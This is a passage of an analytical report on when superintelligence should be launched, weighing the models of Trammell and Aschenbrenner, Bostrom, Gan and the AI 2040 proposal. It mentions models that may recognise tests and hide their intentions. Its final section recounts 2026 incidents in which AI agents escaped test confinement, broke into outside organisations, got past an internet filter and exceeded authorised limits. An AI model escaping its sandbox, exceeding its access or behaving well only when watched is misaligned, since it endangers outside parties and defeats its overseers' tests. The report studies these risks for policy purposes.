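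People in a poor society value extra consumption highly and accept new dangers to get it. As they grow richer, another dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend a larger share on safety. Yearly risk therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this a Kuznets curve, a term economists also use for pollution that rises and then falls as countries get richer. In their model, humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if the value of an extra dollar more than halves whenever consumption doubles. Otherwise, spending on safety never grows fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

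In an example from the December 2024 version of the paper, the risk of catastrophe is about 0.1% a year today, rises for roughly another 25 years and then declines over centuries. Humanity's chance of surviving all of it is about 65%. If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, humanity would skip ten years with a combined risk of about 1.1%, and its chance of survival would rise by 0.7 percentage points. This assumes the jump itself is harmless. If the jump carried even a 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of survival would fall.

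This makes the example hard to apply to superintelligence, because much of the danger comes from its arrival. When development causes the risk and there is no safety policy, going faster adds to total risk if the speed exponent is above 1. With the best possible policy, that threshold rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. It rises because faster development prompts people to spend more on safety. In the example, β is 2 and γ is 1.5, so the threshold is 5. But it stays at 1 until people start giving up consumption for safety, which in the example happens about 25 years from now.

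Actual policy may also be much worse than the model assumes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes even by conventional standards. In a comment quoted in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman also criticised an earlier version of the model for treating safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. A company racing a rival gains from its own speed and shares the danger with everyone else, so it will spend less on safety than a single planner for the whole world would. Growing wealth also buys safety only while people control how to spend it. Growiec (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calls for stronger safeguards against irreversible harm from AI.

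The December 2025 revision of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper puts more emphasis on the danger from speed. In a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026) by 2PM, a business commentary site, they explain that if risk rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, the safest rate of growth may be finite. They conclude that faster growth involves no trade-off between consumption and safety below that rate, but does above it. 2PM concludes that risk can be "outrun", which goes well beyond the passage it quotes. The paper gives no reason to think that companies racing to build superintelligence are below the safest rate.

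### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. He counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

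(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be one in three. If it also made life twice as good, the limit would be two in three.

Never launching is not the only alternative, because safety research can reduce the risk while people wait. Suppose research reduces the risk at a rate r, the death rate before launch is m₀ = 1/40 a year, and the death rate after a successful launch is m₁ = 1/1,400. Bostrom's formula then implies that waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk of launching is above

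(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Above this level, another year of research saves more life expectancy than people lose to ordinary deaths during that year. The table shows the formula's results for different starting risks and rates of progress.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
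| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The formula gives the longest delays when the risk is high and research is slow but still useful. Waiting is usually pointless if research achieves almost nothing, and very fast research finishes most of the work quickly. The risk can still be high at the best time to launch. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, the formula puts that time at the point when the chance that the AI will kill everyone has fallen to 19%.

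Bostrom adds that caring less about the distant future favours a later launch, because most of the extra centuries of life then count for little. But it can favour an earlier launch if life would be much better afterwards. People may also value their 1,000th year less than their 50th, which favours more caution but rarely changes the recommendation much.

### Why he would pause at the end

Bostrom divides the wait into the time until a sufficiently capable system exists and the time its developers then pause before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after the system is ready, because researchers could then study the actual system, test it in confinement and use it to help with their work. He imagines very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as only the hard problems remain.

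Suppose a finished system has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and research halves the risk in the first year but reduces it by only 10% a year after that. After one year, the risk is 15%. At the slower rate, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is above 19%, so under the formula it is better to launch. This is why the best pauses in Bostrom's model usually last from a few months to a few years. In some scenarios, he would even build the system faster to reach the productive pause sooner. In one, the system would normally take five years to build, but the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

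Bostrom assumes a particular order of fast and slow progress, and gives plausible reasons for it but no measurements. If the most useful research can be done on weaker systems, rushing past them wastes the safest time to do it.

A more dangerous world also shortens the best pause. Systems slightly weaker than superintelligence might help people make biological weapons, run swarms of armed drones or start a major war. If such dangers doubled the death rate, the best pause for a system with a 50% risk that halves every year would fall from 3.9 years to 2.9. A medical breakthrough that greatly slowed ageing would lengthen the best pause, because people could survive a longer wait for safer AI.

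Bostrom also replaces the fixed launch date with a rule that depends on test results. In his example, the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk. One pass lowers the average estimate of the initial risk from 50% to 20%, and a second lowers it to 12%. The developers can launch early if the system passes, but they continue working if it keeps failing.

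Such a rule works only if developers obey it when the test results are inconvenient. The tests are also much better at distinguishing terrible systems from tolerable ones than at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk. A worse problem is that a capable system might behave well because it knows it is being tested. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, an essay critical of Bostrom, points to growing evidence that current models are beginning to recognise when they are being tested. A system that can hide its intentions could pass every test, so its developers would learn very little from repeated passes.

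### Whose lives count, and who decides

Bostrom's answer depends largely on counting only people now alive. Someone who cared only about humanity's long-term survival would replace the yearly death rate of 2.5% in the formula with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1%, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, and a successful launch would end it, the best delay is 29 years instead of eight months for a system with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. This optimistically assumes that research keeps reducing the system's risk at the same rate throughout. Still, changing whose lives count affects the answer far more here than most of the refinements in Bostrom's paper do.

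Bostrom says openly that his analysis considers only people alive today, and he leaves the wider analysis for later work. He notes that he concluded in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified if future generations count. Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's choice to publish the narrower analysis first, because officials or company leaders might act on it before the wider analysis exists. Bostrom warns that his models don't support any particular policy on their own, but his summary of them, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is easy to read as advice.

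Another troubling result of adding up years of life is that it can favour a launch that is certain to kill most people. Bostrom writes in a footnote that x could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of humanity and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average is then 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 years people have now, so the simple calculation favours launching. Even if later years are given less value, using a figure Bostrom takes from health economics, the calculation still favours launching when up to about 93% of people would die.

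If survival were purely random, each person would face the same gamble as in a launch that kills either everyone or no one. But people may reasonably reject that gamble too, and in practice the survivors might be the people who controlled the system.

The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but the developers of superintelligence would decide for everyone. Haggstrom wants the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches such a system. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey. A majority that chose to wait would also harm people who are dying now and might have been cured, but it could change its mind later, which would be impossible after extinction.

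In Bostrom's models, one decision-maker can set the launch date. He admits that nobody has such control, and lists many ways an attempted pause could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may refuse a later, more useful one. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computing power might pile up during a pause and cause a sudden leap when it ends, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

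He considers it less risky for the leading developer to use its own lead for extra precautions, because this requires no new authority and the pause ends when a rival catches up. But he says any lead today is only a few months. Many of the pauses that come out best in his models are longer than that, so a company acting alone could not complete them without losing its lead.

### The proposal to wait until 2040

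The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, wants governments to create the time that individual companies lack. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends rather than predicts that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to a podcast summary, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries make a deal that each can verify, and they ban runaway self-improvement by AI. They use the extra decade to learn how to control AI, spread its power more widely and keep the process reversible.

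Axios' *First look* reports that several companies in several countries would keep developing AI, but slowly and openly, sharing nearly everything except the model files so that outsiders could check their work. The economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. A slower path to superintelligence would therefore still put most people through a faster change than any reform in this report.

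In Bostrom's basic model, whether a ten-year delay is worthwhile depends on the risk in 2030 and how much the delay would reduce it. If the risk would be 50%, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk below about 37%. If the risk would be 20%, the delay is too long even if it eliminates the risk, because about 620 million people would die in the meantime, at 170,000 deaths a day. But an economy that doubled every year would probably save many of them through better medicine, so the model overstates the harm from this particular delay.

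Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development have criticised the plan and dismissed the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. The plan does not depend on that being inevitable, since a 50% risk would justify a long delay. The larger difficulty is getting governments to agree. Kokotajlo told Axios that a good policy is still worth recommending to an audience that will probably not listen. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter treaty that would halt dangerous research. They also concede that the political will does not exist, and warn that advances in AI could make such a treaty less effective.

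The AI Futures Project has also suggested rules for individual companies, including a 1% monthly limit on the existential risk each may cause, as judged by outside assessors. A company at that limit every month would still have an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a year.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) tested whether a company could obey a similar limit without falling more than a year behind schedule and losing its lead. His scenario starts with an AI that can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, development from there takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, according to figures from the AI Futures Project. To stay within the limit, safety research has to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous. Even if the company used all its computers for safety research, this would take about 17 of the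 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can both stay within the limit and meet the deadline.

His main plan is to do safety research first and then develop the AI at the original pace. The company's computing power quadruples every year, so after a year's wait it can match the original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for safety. The plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even when safety research is barely productive enough for it to work. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years.

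Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so the exact figures mean little. His model still shows a weakness in Bostrom's approach of waiting until the end to pause. A late pause cannot undo danger people have already faced, so the approach is safe only if the system does little harm while its developers are still building and testing it.

### The pauses of 2026

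In 2026, AI systems caused harm during testing. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

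Only months before, Anthropic had weakened its promise to stop in such a situation. Its earlier safety policy committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is consistent with Bostrom's point that a company can only pause for as long as its lead lasts, but it also means that the promise doesn't apply in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

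Both companies nevertheless paused some of their work that summer.

| Company | What happened | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Training its latest models for release by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions | Two weeks, announced on 18 August; its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its models broke into three organisations | Outside hacking tests and its riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
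| OpenAI | On 20 September, an agent got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot | The affected training run, then all other training, testing and operation with tool use, broadly defined, for its most capable models | No end date; OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place |

According to Press Trust of India (September 2026), OpenAI's report attributed the September pause to the incident on the 20th, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the dates of the August pause, and Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

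OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This decision comes closest to Bostrom's rule, because OpenAI tested a finished system and withheld it over a bad result.

The other pauses began only after a system had reached outside computers. They lasted weeks, while the recommended pause in his models is often months or years. His figures don't apply directly, though, because none of these systems was superintelligent. The incidents are a stronger objection to his distinction between having a system and deploying it, because an AI model that can break out of a test already endangers other people, and a pause before its public release doesn't protect them.

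The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to continue. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run. Two weeks may have been enough to fix those faults, but outsiders couldn't check this against a condition set in advance, because there wasn't one.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. According to Gan, he argued that slowing down could allow a year or two for safety research. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Evaluators could make a gate more credible, but neither promise slows development by itself. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new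 model, Claude Opus 5.5. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

The US government refused to impose a slower pace. The Associated Press reported on 29 September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. On the same day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold further talks by November. This agreement falls far short of the verified slowdown in *AI 2040*, but the two governments would need a channel like this before they could negotiate such a slowdown.
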